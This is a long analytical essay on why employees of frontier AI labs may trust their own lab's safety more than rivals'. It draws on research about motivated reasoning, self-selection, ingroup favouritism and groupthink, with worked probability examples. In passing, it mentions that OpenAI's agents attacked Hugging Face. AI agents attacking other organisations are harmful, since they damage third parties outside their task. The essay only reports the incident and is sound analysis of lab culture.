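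Suppose an employee is 90% sure that their lab tests its models carefully, while somebody at a rival lab thinks the chance is 50%. A leaked memo then says that the testing is sloppy. Both think such a memo has an 80% chance of appearing if the lab is careless and a 20% chance if it is careful, perhaps because disgruntled staff exaggerate. By the rules of probability, the employee should now be 69% sure that the lab is careful:

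(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

The same calculation lowers the rival's estimate from 50% to 20%. The employee and the rival have read the same memo and reasoned without bias, but they now disagree more than before. Anyone who saw only their conclusions might accuse the employee of making excuses for their lab.

This is a serious problem for anyone who cites lab staff's beliefs as evidence that they are biased. It is less of a problem for the mock lawsuit, where chance decided who played the motorcyclist, so the two sides should have started with similar beliefs. It also doesn't explain where the employee's 90% came from. That figure could reflect years of watching careful colleagues or of motivated reasoning.

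In reply to the older version of the objection, Kunda said that the few researchers who had ruled out prior beliefs got similar results to those who hadn't. She also pointed to evidence that feelings are involved, which they shouldn't be if the process is purely intellectual. People usually change their attitudes to fit something they regret doing, but in one experiment they didn't if they had taken a tranquilliser.

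Much of this research is old, however, and many findings in the social sciences have failed to replicate. The blog Replication Index cites a 2026 paper by Tyner and colleagues in which only about half of the originally significant claims replicated. The most relevant finding here is that people randomly given a side come to favour it. It has appeared in several different experiments, so it seems safer than most. The size of the effect, and how much a financial stake adds to it, are much less certain. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists three basic questions about the subject as still open.

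It's also unclear whether the bias in these experiments is motivated at all. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias", because people remain biased after they give up the role and no longer have a reason to favour that side. He draws on Engel and Glockner (2014). *Role Induced Bias in Court* studied people drafting arguments for a prosecutor or a defence lawyer. Perhaps preparing one side's case simply organises the evidence into a story that stays in the person's mind.

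If bias outlasts its cause, asking staff for their opinions before and after they sell their shares could fail to detect bias that came from the shares. People whose shares had persuaded them to trust their lab might trust it just as much after selling everything. A change in opinion after a sale would still be informative, but the absence of one would be weaker evidence against bias than it seems.

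### How much of this applies to AI labs

Frontier labs have several of the conditions that should strengthen these biases. The evidence about which lab is safest is ambiguous, and staff see most of it when they already have a side. Feedback is also poor. Babcock and colleagues doubted that experience would rid litigants of their bias, because a person would have to lose in court many times before suspecting their own judgement, and might well blame unfair judges instead. Lab staff find out quickly if a new model is rude or easy to hack, but they can't learn from repeated experience whether their lab would keep control of a superintelligence.

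The main difference between lab staff and auditors is that lab staff would die in the catastrophe they might be underestimating, while the losses from bad accounts usually fall on people other than the auditor who approved them.

An individual employee's beliefs have little effect on whether they survive. Suppose that quitting would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a million and cost the employee $2 million in unvested shares. Even if they valued their own life at $100 million, the extra safety would be worth only $100 to them. A selfish employee therefore has little reason to find out whether their lab is dangerous, because wrongly believing it is safe barely raises their own risk.

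Concern for others should do much more than fear for themselves to keep staff honest about the risk. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. But the same concern makes it more painful for staff to conclude that their own work is making things worse.

Timing may weaken the fear further. Moore and colleagues argue that immediate, certain rewards influence judgement more than distant, uncertain punishments, so they doubt that the threat of prosecution would make auditors objective. Lab staff are paid every month and see their colleagues every day. Extinction is only a possibility, though some of them expect it within a few years.

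Lab leaders are in a different position because their decisions could noticeably change their own chance of survival, which gives them a stronger selfish reason to be right. But they also have the most money at stake and have usually spent the longest defending the lab's strategy. The experiments can't show whether the selfish reason to be right would outweigh these other influences.

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and members of the public, along with some auditors. None were lab staff, so applying the results to OpenAI or Anthropic is an argument by analogy. Researchers could fairly easily test staff directly by adapting the exercise that worked on the MBA students. They could ask a random half of the staff at each lab to list ways their own lab might be more dangerous than its rivals, and then ask everyone to estimate the risk from each lab.

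Because people would be randomly assigned to write a list, different prior beliefs couldn't explain the result. If those who wrote one had a much smaller trust gap, the others had probably been overlooking weaknesses they already knew about. If the gap was the same in both groups, that neglect would be a less likely explanation for it.

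## Do labs attract and keep people who already think them safe?

Staff can trust their own lab too much even if none of them is biased, because people who think a lab is dangerous are less likely to work there. Participants in the mock lawsuit were randomly assigned a side, but researchers at labs like Anthropic and OpenAI choose where to apply, which offer to accept, and later whether to stay.

### How a trust gap can arise without bias

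Suppose the true chance that a lab will cause a catastrophe is 20%. Outsiders' estimates of it are honest and correct on average, but they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two thirds of them fall between 10% and 30%. Only people who put the risk at 15% or less are willing to join.

That cut-off is half a standard deviation below the average, and about 31% of people fall below it. Their average estimate is:

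20 − 10 × (0.352 / 0.309) = 8.6%

Here 0.352 is the height of a standard bell curve at the cut-off, and 0.309 is the share of people below it. A bell curve also gives about 2% of people impossible estimates below zero, but counting those as zero raises the average only to 8.9%.

Suppose a rival lab is equally risky. The staff were not selected for their views of the rival, so on average they put its risk at 20%. Their trust gap is about 11 points, although the true gap is zero and nobody has reasoned badly. This is slightly above the 10-point break-even gap in the earlier two-lab example, so they would wrongly conclude that their lab should hurry.

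An employee could correct for this by asking the people who weren't willing to join, but those are the people an employee is least likely to meet at work. In the example, that group puts the lab's risk at 25.1% on average, and combining both groups gives the right answer of 20%.

The gap is smaller if people make similar mistakes about both labs. For example, someone who thinks AI is easy to control will give a low risk estimate for any lab. If errors about the two labs have a correlation of 0.5, staff put the rival's risk at 14.3% and their trust gap falls to 5.7 points. If the errors are identical, there is no gap. Selection therefore creates a trust gap only if people disagree about particular labs, not just about AI in general.

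Both kinds of disagreement probably affect who works at a lab. People who decide against working in AI at all don't join any lab. Amodei writes that in his early years in AI he faced a "haunting question" about whether to work in the field.

A trust gap can also arise without a cut-off. Suppose everyone takes a job at one of two equally risky labs and picks the one they think is safer. If their errors about the two labs are unrelated, the average employee at each lab puts their own lab's risk at 14.4% and the other's at 25.6%. The gap would be the same if the true risk at both labs were 50%, as long as people's estimates varied just as much.

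| Who joins | Average estimate for own lab | Average estimate for rival | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who put the lab's risk at 15% or less | 8.6% | 20% | 11.4 points |
| The same, with errors about the two labs correlated at 0.5 | 8.6% | 14.3% | 5.7 points |
| People who put the lab's risk at 25% or less | 14.9% | 20% | 5.1 points |
| Everyone, at whichever lab they think is safer | 14.4% | 25.6% | 11.3 points |

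The third row could describe a lab that pays very well. High pay leads people with more doubts about the lab's safety to join, so it weakens this kind of selection, but it also gives those people a conflict of interest.

### How organisations come to employ similar people

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that people seek out organisations whose goals resemble their own, organisations hire the applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Psychologists call this the attraction-selection-attrition model. The process starts with the founder's goals, because the founder chooses the first staff. Schneider thought that an organisation's character came mainly from who worked there, and that its staff could become so alike that they failed to notice when it needed to change.

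In 1998, Schneider and three colleagues compared the personality scores of about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations. Managers at the same organisation were more alike than would be expected by chance. But the scores came from the Myers-Briggs test, which many psychologists consider a poor measure, and which doesn't cover people's opinions of their employer. The study makes it plausible that people at the same lab are alike, but we can't use it to estimate how much more they trust their own lab than its rivals.

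Anthropic filters its recruits fairly openly. Amodei writes that many of them joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. According to Axios, every candidate has a culture interview that covers a moral quandary they have faced and the question about safety and the share price. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, remembers a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had. He said yes, though he couldn't quite tell whether the job offer depended on it.

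These filters favour people who care about Anthropic's mission. In practice they probably also favour people who trust the company, because somebody who cares about AI safety and thinks Anthropic is reckless has little reason to apply.

Amodei also asks new recruits to write a document telling the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, he told a conference in 2024 (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). He said that after about five of these, the other company gets sick of it and soon has a team doing the same thing. If so, the practice makes rivals safer and narrows the real gap in safety between the labs.

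It might also widen the gap that recruits perceive. Listing the weaknesses in their own case made the MBA students in the mock lawsuit less biased, and Anthropic's recruits do nearly the opposite just as they join. Nobody has tested whether this affects the recruits' beliefs.

### Labs founded on distrust of other labs

Founders choose their lab even more deliberately than employees do, and several of them started one because they didn't trust the people running another.

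In May 2015, when Google already owned DeepMind, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI email archives*, a collection of correspondence released mostly through the lawsuit between the two men. Altman had also noticed the problem with equity before OpenAI existed. In June 2015, he proposed giving researchers a financial reward "uncorrelated to what they build", which he thought would remove some of the conflict of interest.

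Musk worried about who would control the technology. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him warning about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that he feared DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Musk has also said that Google co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously enough.

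These fears made him want OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency", as he wrote in a 2016 email published in OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). He wrote that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and he thought it was much better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them.

OpenAI's founders soon applied the same argument to each other. During the 2017 negotiations over a for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to create a structure in which he could become the dictator. They also told Altman that they had been unable to fully trust his judgement. Musk left in 2018 and started a rival lab, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI published its account of these events while he was suing the company, so it had reason to choose messages that made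 him look bad, but the emails are real.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and didn't deserve to be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei.

OpenAI's speed doesn't seem to have been the main complaint. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei had argued inside OpenAI for scaling up its language models as fast as possible, but against releasing them immediately. He has since written that he expected AI to be less dangerous overall with Anthropic in the industry than without it.

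Sutskever took part in a failed attempt to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023. He left the following year and announced Safe Superintelligence a month later, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*. The company promised to keep its safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", which reads like a criticism of OpenAI, although the announcement did not say so. The company also promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

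A split like this can increase trust at the old lab as well as the new one. Suppose half of a lab's 100 staff think it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and half think 30%, an average of 20%. If 30 of the more worried staff leave to start a competitor, the average among the remaining 70 falls to 15.7%, though none of them has changed their mind. Everyone at the competitor still puts the old lab's risk at 30%.

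A less flattering explanation for all these new labs is ambition. A commenter on the email archive suspected that Musk would have found fault with whoever was ahead, because people like him want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than anyone else. If that were the main motive, the commenter argued, founders would show surprisingly little interest in joining somebody else's project to improve it.

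By that test, the founders of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence look better than Musk. They had worked at OpenAI for years, and Sutskever had tried to change its leadership before he left. Ambition could still have affected their decision to start new labs, since they could have campaigned for regulation or worked at a university instead.

Starting a lab because another one seems dangerous can speed up the other lab. OpenAI's founders had wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, but Hao reports that GPT-3, the large language model that Amodei's team built at OpenAI, convinced Google's DeepMind to put more resources into language models.

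### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a similar kind of selection among groups deciding whether to act. Suppose several groups all want what is best for the world, and any one of them can take a step that affects everybody. If each relies on its own judgement, the step goes ahead as soon as one group thinks it is a good idea. That group will be the most optimistic, so its estimate of the step's value is likely to be too high.

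For example, suppose that starting another AI lab would be harmful, and that each group that could start one estimates the effect with an error whose standard deviation is as large as the harm. A single group has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the lab would do good. If more groups make independent errors, the chance that at least one starts a lab rises to 58% with five groups and 82% with ten, even if each group is just as sensible as before, because there are more opportunities for one to be wrong.

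Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that groups in this position should defer to each other more than they naturally would. The groups could pool their evidence and decide together. If they can't talk, each could lower its own estimate, because its decision matters only when the others have declined to act. They could also follow a rule, such as acting only if most of them would approve.

The founders of AI labs don't fit the model exactly. They had read many of the same arguments and often knew each other, so their errors were probably related, which weakens the curse. They also stood to gain money and fame, unlike the well-meaning groups in the model. And if another careful lab really does make the world safer, it helps that only one group has to recognize this for the lab to be founded.

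The curse is nonetheless a reason to be wary of a founder who says nobody else will act responsibly. Other people had the same fears about Google or OpenAI but did not start a lab. Some lacked the money or the skill, but others presumably thought a new competitor would make things worse. We hear much less from them because people who decide against starting a lab are rarely interviewed about it.

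### People who join a lab they think is dangerous

Anthropic's early employees were more worried about AI than outsiders were, the opposite of what we would expect if people joined labs only when they thought the risk was low. Nolan reports that most of them came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers.

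Vendrov joined in late 2022, when about 40 people worked in the office. He recalls somebody saying at lunch that they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them were there because the technology was cool and they wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on.

So a simple cut-off, where only people who think the risk is low join, poorly describes how Anthropic recruited. But people who fear AI can still compare labs, as in the last row of the table, and Carlsmith, who was very afraid of AI, did so when he joined. Many people like him could produce a large trust gap at a company even if most of its staff were very afraid of AI.

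Some people also join for reasons that have little to do with how safe the lab is. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith writes that he thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, but that this wasn't decisive, because he could have justified working at a harmful company if his own work there did enough good. He thought some safety researchers he knew were right to work at organisations he considered much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic. Someone who reasons like this can join a lab and stay there without trusting it.

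Before joining Anthropic, Vendrov was leaning towards another offer, a two-month contract on OpenAI's governance team. He changed his mind when an Anthropic co-founder said that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted the co-founder. Vendrov was persuaded by confidence in one person rather than by a comparison of the two labs' safety work.

Within weeks, Vendrov doubted that Anthropic's approach to alignment would work on more powerful systems. But his colleagues were brilliant and its leaders responded well to criticism, so, he writes, "I swallow my doubts". He was a junior employee and is recalling only a few months. Still, he developed doubts at work and talked himself out of them, which is an example of influence after joining rather than selection.

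Researchers could separate selection from the effects of working at a lab by asking people to estimate the risk from each lab when they receive a job offer and again a year later. If selection explains the trust gap, people who accept should already have it when they get the offer, and those who decline should not. If the gap appears or grows during the year, staff have learned something or their new surroundings have influenced them. Researchers would also need to track people who quit, because the average could change when doubters leave, even if nobody changes their mind.

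### Anthropic's staff after it grew

Anthropic's early staff are now a small minority. The company grew from 85 people to 300 within a year, apparently 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. It had about 950 by November 2024, according to Contrary Research, when Amodei said it had slowed hiring to maintain quality. It had roughly 2,000 in early 2026, according to a summary of Olson's column *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, and 5,300 by the time it went public in November 2026.

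Even if nobody had left, the first 300 would make up less than 6% of that total, and at least 62% of the staff would have joined since early 2026. This fits the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the typical employee has been there about nine months, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026).

These newcomers may have joined for different reasons. Axios reported in August 2026 that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were coming for the right reasons, according to someone familiar with his thinking. Two former employees said that interviewers had not always asked about the share price, but candidates were describing the question online by 2025. Anthropic seems to have added it as the money involved grew.

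It is not obvious that the filter has worked. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Before Carlsmith started work there in November 2025, he believed he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical employee or leader. This was an outsider's impression, but he knew many people at the company.

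If newer staff care less about which lab is safest, selection should give them a smaller trust gap than the early staff had. They might also be less worried about AI, which would fit Marks's claim that senior staff are the most concerned. But newcomers who haven't thought much about the risks could adopt their colleagues' beliefs about the company, which would make their trust gap just as large.

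Self-selection may have become stronger among safety researchers. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". People who believe that are unlikely to apply to work there. In 2021, joining Anthropic was a natural choice for someone frightened of AI. By late 2026, with protesters outside its headquarters, a safety researcher who joined had probably heard the case against the company and rejected it.

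The mix of staff also affects who controls the company. Anthropic says in its registration statement that it will issue employees other than the co-founders a special class of share, which carries no economic rights but lets them vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz noted that the founders need the employees' support to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When the founders want to take a risk, employees hired for their concern about AI might be more likely to withhold that support than employees who joined for other reasons.

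### Too many safety researchers at one lab

Carlsmith worried that Anthropic already employed too many of the people who work on AI safety. They might come to think alike or become less willing to criticise the company, some might do more good elsewhere, and the field would depend too heavily on one organisation. He thought safety researchers should seriously consider nonprofits, governments and other AI companies before joining Anthropic. But he believed that Anthropic was the best place for his own work and that having many colleagues with the same concerns was useful, so he accepted that he was adding to the problem.

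He also took precautions against being influenced. He had published his main views on AI before he joined, and he planned to stay in touch with people who saw things differently. Outsiders can compare his earlier writing with what he says later, which they can't do for most employees.

Concentrating safety researchers at one lab can partly justify their belief that it is safer than its rivals. If careful people gather at the lab they think is careful, it becomes more careful, and its rivals lose people who might have improved them. Its staff would then be right that the other labs are more dangerous, but their own choices would be part of the reason.

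Suppose two labs are equally likely to build advanced AI first. A safety team of 100 would cut either lab's risk by 5 points, while a team of 200 would cut it by only 7, because the most useful work gets done first. If 200 researchers divide evenly between the labs, the total risk falls by 5 points. If they all join the same lab, it falls by 3.5. A researcher who joins the safer lab may therefore make less difference there than at the other lab, unless the other lab's managers would ignore them.

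## Why do colleagues trust each other more than they trust rivals?

People tend to favour members of their own group and expect better behaviour from them. So a researcher who joined a lab with no strong opinion of it might come to trust it more than its rivals just because they have colleagues there. The effect is usually modest in experiments, though. Colleagues also know each other better than they know strangers, which would produce some difference in trust even without bias.

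### How much people favour their own group

In a typical experiment, people play a game such as the prisoner's dilemma after hearing whether the other player belongs to their own group, which might be a university, a nation or a team the experimenters have just made up. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu combined 212 such results in *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (2014). On average, people cooperated more with their own group, by 0.32 standard deviations. If you picked at random one person playing with an insider and another playing with an outsider, the first would be more cooperative about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if group membership made no difference.

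Balliet and his co-authors concluded that people mostly favoured insiders rather than punished outsiders. If lab staff are similar, the trust gap would come more from thinking too well of their colleagues than from thinking too badly of rivals. Coxon's remark about "excessive paranoia" towards OpenAI and China suggests the opposite.

People can be generous to colleagues without trusting them. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) points out that a player may help an insider because they care more about insiders or because they expect insiders to behave better. Only the second resembles the trust gap, which is a belief about what people will do. *The development of ingroup favoritism in repeated social dilemmas* reports that the meta-analysis found a similar difference in players' expectations, so favouritism does seem to affect beliefs.

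Some studies find much larger effects. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* found that the odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times higher when the other player was an insider. At that ratio, someone with an even chance of being generous to an outsider would have an 82% chance of being generous to an insider. The people who were most generous in general also discriminated most between insiders and outsiders, so a lab that hires idealists can't assume they will be even-handed.

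But many people don't favour their own group. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* includes a new analysis of data on about 18,000 people in 42 societies. Of these people, 48% cooperated more with their compatriots, 32% cooperated more with foreigners and strangers, and 20% treated everyone alike. In *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups*, a field experiment in a mentoring programme, 68% of participants made the same choice whether or not the other person came from their own centre. Half of the rest favoured their own centre, and half favoured the other one.

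These players mostly had small sums at stake and little history with each other. Lab staff spend years together on work they think could decide the future of humanity, so their loyalties may be much stronger. Still, an average effect of a third of a standard deviation does not justify assuming that most staff at a lab are biased in its favour.

### Most people think they are unusually honest

People also have a very high opinion of their own morals. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, asked people online to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, from 1 to 7. For trustworthiness, participants gave themselves a mean of 6.10 and the average person 4.30.

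A difference like this can arise without bias, because people know much more about themselves than about strangers, and it is sensible to give a middling score to someone you know little about. To account for this, Tappin and McKay estimated how highly each person could reasonably have rated themselves, given how they had rated others. On this measure, 90% of the 270 people in the main analysis overrated their own morals. Uncertainty about strangers explained very little of the difference in moral ratings, but all of the average difference in sociability ratings.

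Nearly all participants described themselves as honest and fair, so a person's own honesty was good evidence of how others would describe themselves. Participants made little use of that evidence. Lab staff could make the same mistake with what they know about their colleagues. An Anthropic engineer who finds that everyone in the office is thoughtful and worried about AI has learned something about the kind of person who works at a frontier lab. OpenAI recruits from the same universities and sometimes hires the same people, so the engineer should think better of its staff too.

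The study compared individuals with the average person, so applying it to labs requires assuming that its findings extend to groups. Tappin and McKay also mention that thinking badly of strangers may be defensible, because trusting a dishonest person may be a worse mistake than doubting an honest one. This defence is weaker for AI labs, because wrongly doubting a careful rival can set off a race.

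### Excuses for colleagues and blame for rivals

In 1979 the psychologist Thomas Pettigrew used the term "ultimate attribution error" for people's tendency to blame their own group's failures on circumstances, such as a tight deadline, and another group's on character, such as carelessness. They do the reverse with good behaviour, attributing a colleague's kindness to character and an outsider's to luck or calculation.

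Taylor and Jaggi found this pattern in 1974, when they asked 30 Hindu office clerks in India to explain the behaviour of imaginary Hindus and Muslims. But it isn't universal. Hewstone and Ward reported in 1985 that Malay students in Malaysia made excuses for their own group, while Chinese students there did not.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to replace its promise to pause can easily be explained by either circumstances or character. Its staff could say that the promise made sense only if other developers made it too, while a rival's staff could say that Anthropic never meant it. Similarly, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an OpenAI employee might blame an unusual test environment and an Anthropic employee might blame OpenAI's culture.

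Any of these explanations could be right, but a person's judgment becomes biased if they consistently use one kind for their own lab and the other kind for rivals. They then barely lower their opinion of their own lab after a failure, but treat a rival's failure as full evidence against it. Even if both labs have the same number of accidents, the gap between this person's trust in the two labs widens as the accidents accumulate.

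Researchers could look for the habit by describing an invented safety failure to staff and randomly varying which lab it happened at. If staff blamed character more often when the lab was a rival, that would show that they judge labs differently. The difference could still be justified, because a person who has good evidence that their colleagues are careful should be quicker to suspect circumstances for a failure at their own lab.

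### What staff can see from inside

Lab staff have a lot of evidence about their colleagues. They can read internal discussions, watch safety researchers argue with managers, and see whether anyone listens. They know their rivals mainly through published reports, gossip and news of things that went wrong.

For example, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, October 2026) describes a dispute at OpenAI using leaked Slack messages. Staff with access to the conversation could have watched their colleagues successfully stand up to a senior leader. Staff at Anthropic had to wait for a reporter to obtain the messages, and most internal arguments never leak.

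Suppose two labs each catch 99 out of 100 dangerous mistakes before they do harm. Staff at each lab see their own 99 successes and one failure, but hear only about the other lab's failure. They could correct for this by remembering that successes rarely make the news, but they would have to guess how many the other lab had.

Better information can produce a trust gap even when everybody reasons well. Suppose the average risk from a frontier lab is 25%, and the evidence an employee has suggests 15% for both their own lab and a rival. The evidence about their own lab is reliable, so they move 80% of the way from the average towards it. The evidence about the rival is thin, so they move only 20% of the way:

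own lab: 25 − 0.8 × 10 = 17%

rival: 25 − 0.2 × 10 = 23%

The 6-percentage-point gap in the employee's trust arises without any favouritism. But the same reasoning should lead the employee to trust the rival more if their own lab looks bad from inside. For example, if the evidence suggests 35% for both labs, the estimates become 33% for the employee's own lab and 27% for the rival. Inside information therefore can't explain why staff at every lab would trust their own lab most, unless those who see something alarming leave. Favouritism would be a better explanation if staff at a lab with poor safeguards still thought it the safest.

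Some people at a lab know more about its safety than others. After OpenAI fired them in October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". If so, a salesperson or an engineer on another team may know little more about the lab's safety than a well-read outsider does, and their trust in the lab may really be trust in its safety team.

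What staff see can also change quickly. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI had encouraged open disagreement, but that firing them had left their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI defended the decision, alleging a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). If staff raise fewer concerns, their colleagues will hear less bad news about the lab and may wrongly conclude that it has become safer. Outside evaluators can help to determine whether inside knowledge makes staff right about their own lab.

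### How denial spreads through a group

In the economist Roland Bénabou's model, *Groupthink* (2013), people's willingness to face bad news depends on whether their colleagues face it. The title comes from the psychologist Irving Janis, who used the word for the overconfidence he saw behind disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. The symptoms he listed include a belief in the group's own morality and stereotyped views of outsiders, which together sound a lot like an unjustified trust gap. Later researchers criticised his account of those episodes.

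In Bénabou's model, a group works on a joint project and each member decides whether to keep working, at a cost c. The project is worth θ<sub>H</sub> if it is sound and θ<sub>L</sub> if it is flawed, and everyone starts out believing that it is sound with probability q. A member receives:

θ × (α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others)

α is the share of a person's fate that depends on their own work, and 1 − α is the share that depends on everyone else's. Members also feel hope or dread while they wait for the result, and s is how much those feelings matter to them compared with the result.

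Everyone then learns that the project is flawed. Each member can accept this and stop working, or put it out of their mind and carry on. Those who carry on really do regain their earlier confidence, so they aren't lying.

Suppose θ<sub>H</sub> is 10, θ<sub>L</sub> is −20, q is 80%, α is 0.1, c is 0.2 and s is 0.15. These are the payoffs after the bad news, ignoring any mental effort it takes to look away:

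| | You accept the news | You look away |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues accept the news | 0 | −0.7 |
| Colleagues look away | −20.7 | −19.6 |

If your colleagues accept the news, you are better off accepting it too. Ignoring it would gain you 1.5 points from pleasant hope but lose you 2.2 from your own misguided work. So everyone stops, and nobody is harmed.

If your colleagues ignore the bad news, you will lose 18 points from their work whatever you do. If you accept the news, you will also dread that loss, and lose another 2.7 points. If you ignore it too, you will lose 2.2 points through damage and wasted effort of your own, but you will have hope worth 0.6 points instead of dread, which leaves you slightly better off. Your colleagues are in the same position, so the whole group can remain in denial even though every member would be far better off if they all accepted the news.

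Bénabou shows that a group can settle into either collective realism or collective denial, for some values of s, if:

(1 − q)(θ<sub>H</sub> − θ<sub>L</sub>) < (1 − α)(−θ<sub>L</sub>)

The left side of the condition is a person's ordinary reason for wishing the project were sound, and the right side is the harm they will suffer from their colleagues' mistakes. In the example, these are 6 and 18, so the condition holds. Facing the news and looking away are then both possible when s, which measures how much people care about hope and dread, is between 0.10 and 0.22. Below that range people always face the news, and above it they always look away.

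The condition can hold only if θ<sub>L</sub> is negative, meaning carrying on does more harm than stopping. If θ<sub>L</sub> is positive, colleagues who ignore bad news do something useful, as when a losing football team keeps trying. Their optimism makes the truth less painful for everyone else, so denial doesn't spread.

In a hierarchy, staff tend to copy their leaders' realism or denial, because leaders' mistakes hurt staff more than staff's mistakes hurt leaders. The model also explains why groups treat dissenters badly. Members would benefit from agreeing in advance to protect anyone who brings bad news, but once they are in denial, they may prefer to silence that person.

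This is a theory, and Bénabou says no one had formally studied such denial across a whole firm when he wrote. But he cites experiments in which people who learned how they ranked on an intelligence test adjusted their beliefs less after bad news than after good news. They showed no such bias when the ranking was random. He also mentions that employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its shares. Most never moved the money, though they could have done so at almost any time.

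### The model applied to a lab in a race

Lab staff certainly depend on each other. One engineer among thousands has almost no effect on whether the lab causes a catastrophe, so α is close to zero. An employee can avoid the harm from a reckless bank's collapse by quitting, but quitting a lab doesn't protect anyone from a global catastrophe. Bénabou gives global warming as another danger that individuals can't escape.

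Applied this simply, however, the model predicts more denial than lab staff show, since many of them talk openly about extinction. They also can't escape a rival's mistakes any more than their own lab's. By the same logic, this should tempt them to ignore danger at other labs too, which would make their trust gap smaller.

The race may explain what staff are tempted to deny. θ<sub>L</sub> compares carrying on with stopping, and if the lab stops, a rival may win. Staff who believe the rival is dangerous enough to justify the haste, as in the two-lab model, can accept terrible news about their own lab and still be glad that their colleagues are working hard. θ<sub>L</sub> is positive for them, so they have no reason to deny the news.

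But if the rival were just as careful, the lab would have no good reason to hurry, and θ<sub>L</sub> would become negative. The long hours staff worked would have been making a catastrophe more likely. So staff would find it most painful to learn that their lab is no safer than its rivals, and the model predicts that denial of this would spread.

Nobody has tested this extension of Bénabou's argument on lab staff. It does fit Coxon's description of colleagues who understood the danger but believed that nobody else would act responsibly. It fits Carlsmith less well, since he joined Anthropic while saying publicly that it might need to drop out of the race.

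### The letter demanding Sam Altman's return

OpenAI's staff were unusually united in November 2023. On Friday 17 November, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned to the company within days.

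The signatures don't necessarily show that the staff trusted Altman. Gulf News reported that the signatories included Sutskever, who had voted to fire him three days earlier, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she said no when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth.

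Staff had a financial reason to sign, whatever they thought of Altman. They were about to sell shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, in a sale due to close in early December. Fortune (2023) judged the sale "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. The Information's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* quoted three former employees who no longer expected it to go ahead, or expected a lower price if it did. It also reported that the sale appeared safe as staff worked to bring Altman back.

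Staff also had reason to fear that OpenAI would collapse. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). This became more plausible as more people signed. Someone who distrusted Altman might have refused to sign first, but once 700 colleagues had threatened to leave, anyone who refused risked being left at an empty company with worthless shares. The last few hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what people believed than the first few dozen.

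Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, has offered several explanations for why staff supported him. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* quotes her as saying that some staff were about to make a lot of money, while others loved their team or cared about their work. She also said people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Toner had lost the argument and had good reason to play down support for him. According to the post, her explanation is surely true in part, but she doesn't show that these motives made the letter worthless as evidence about the board's decision.

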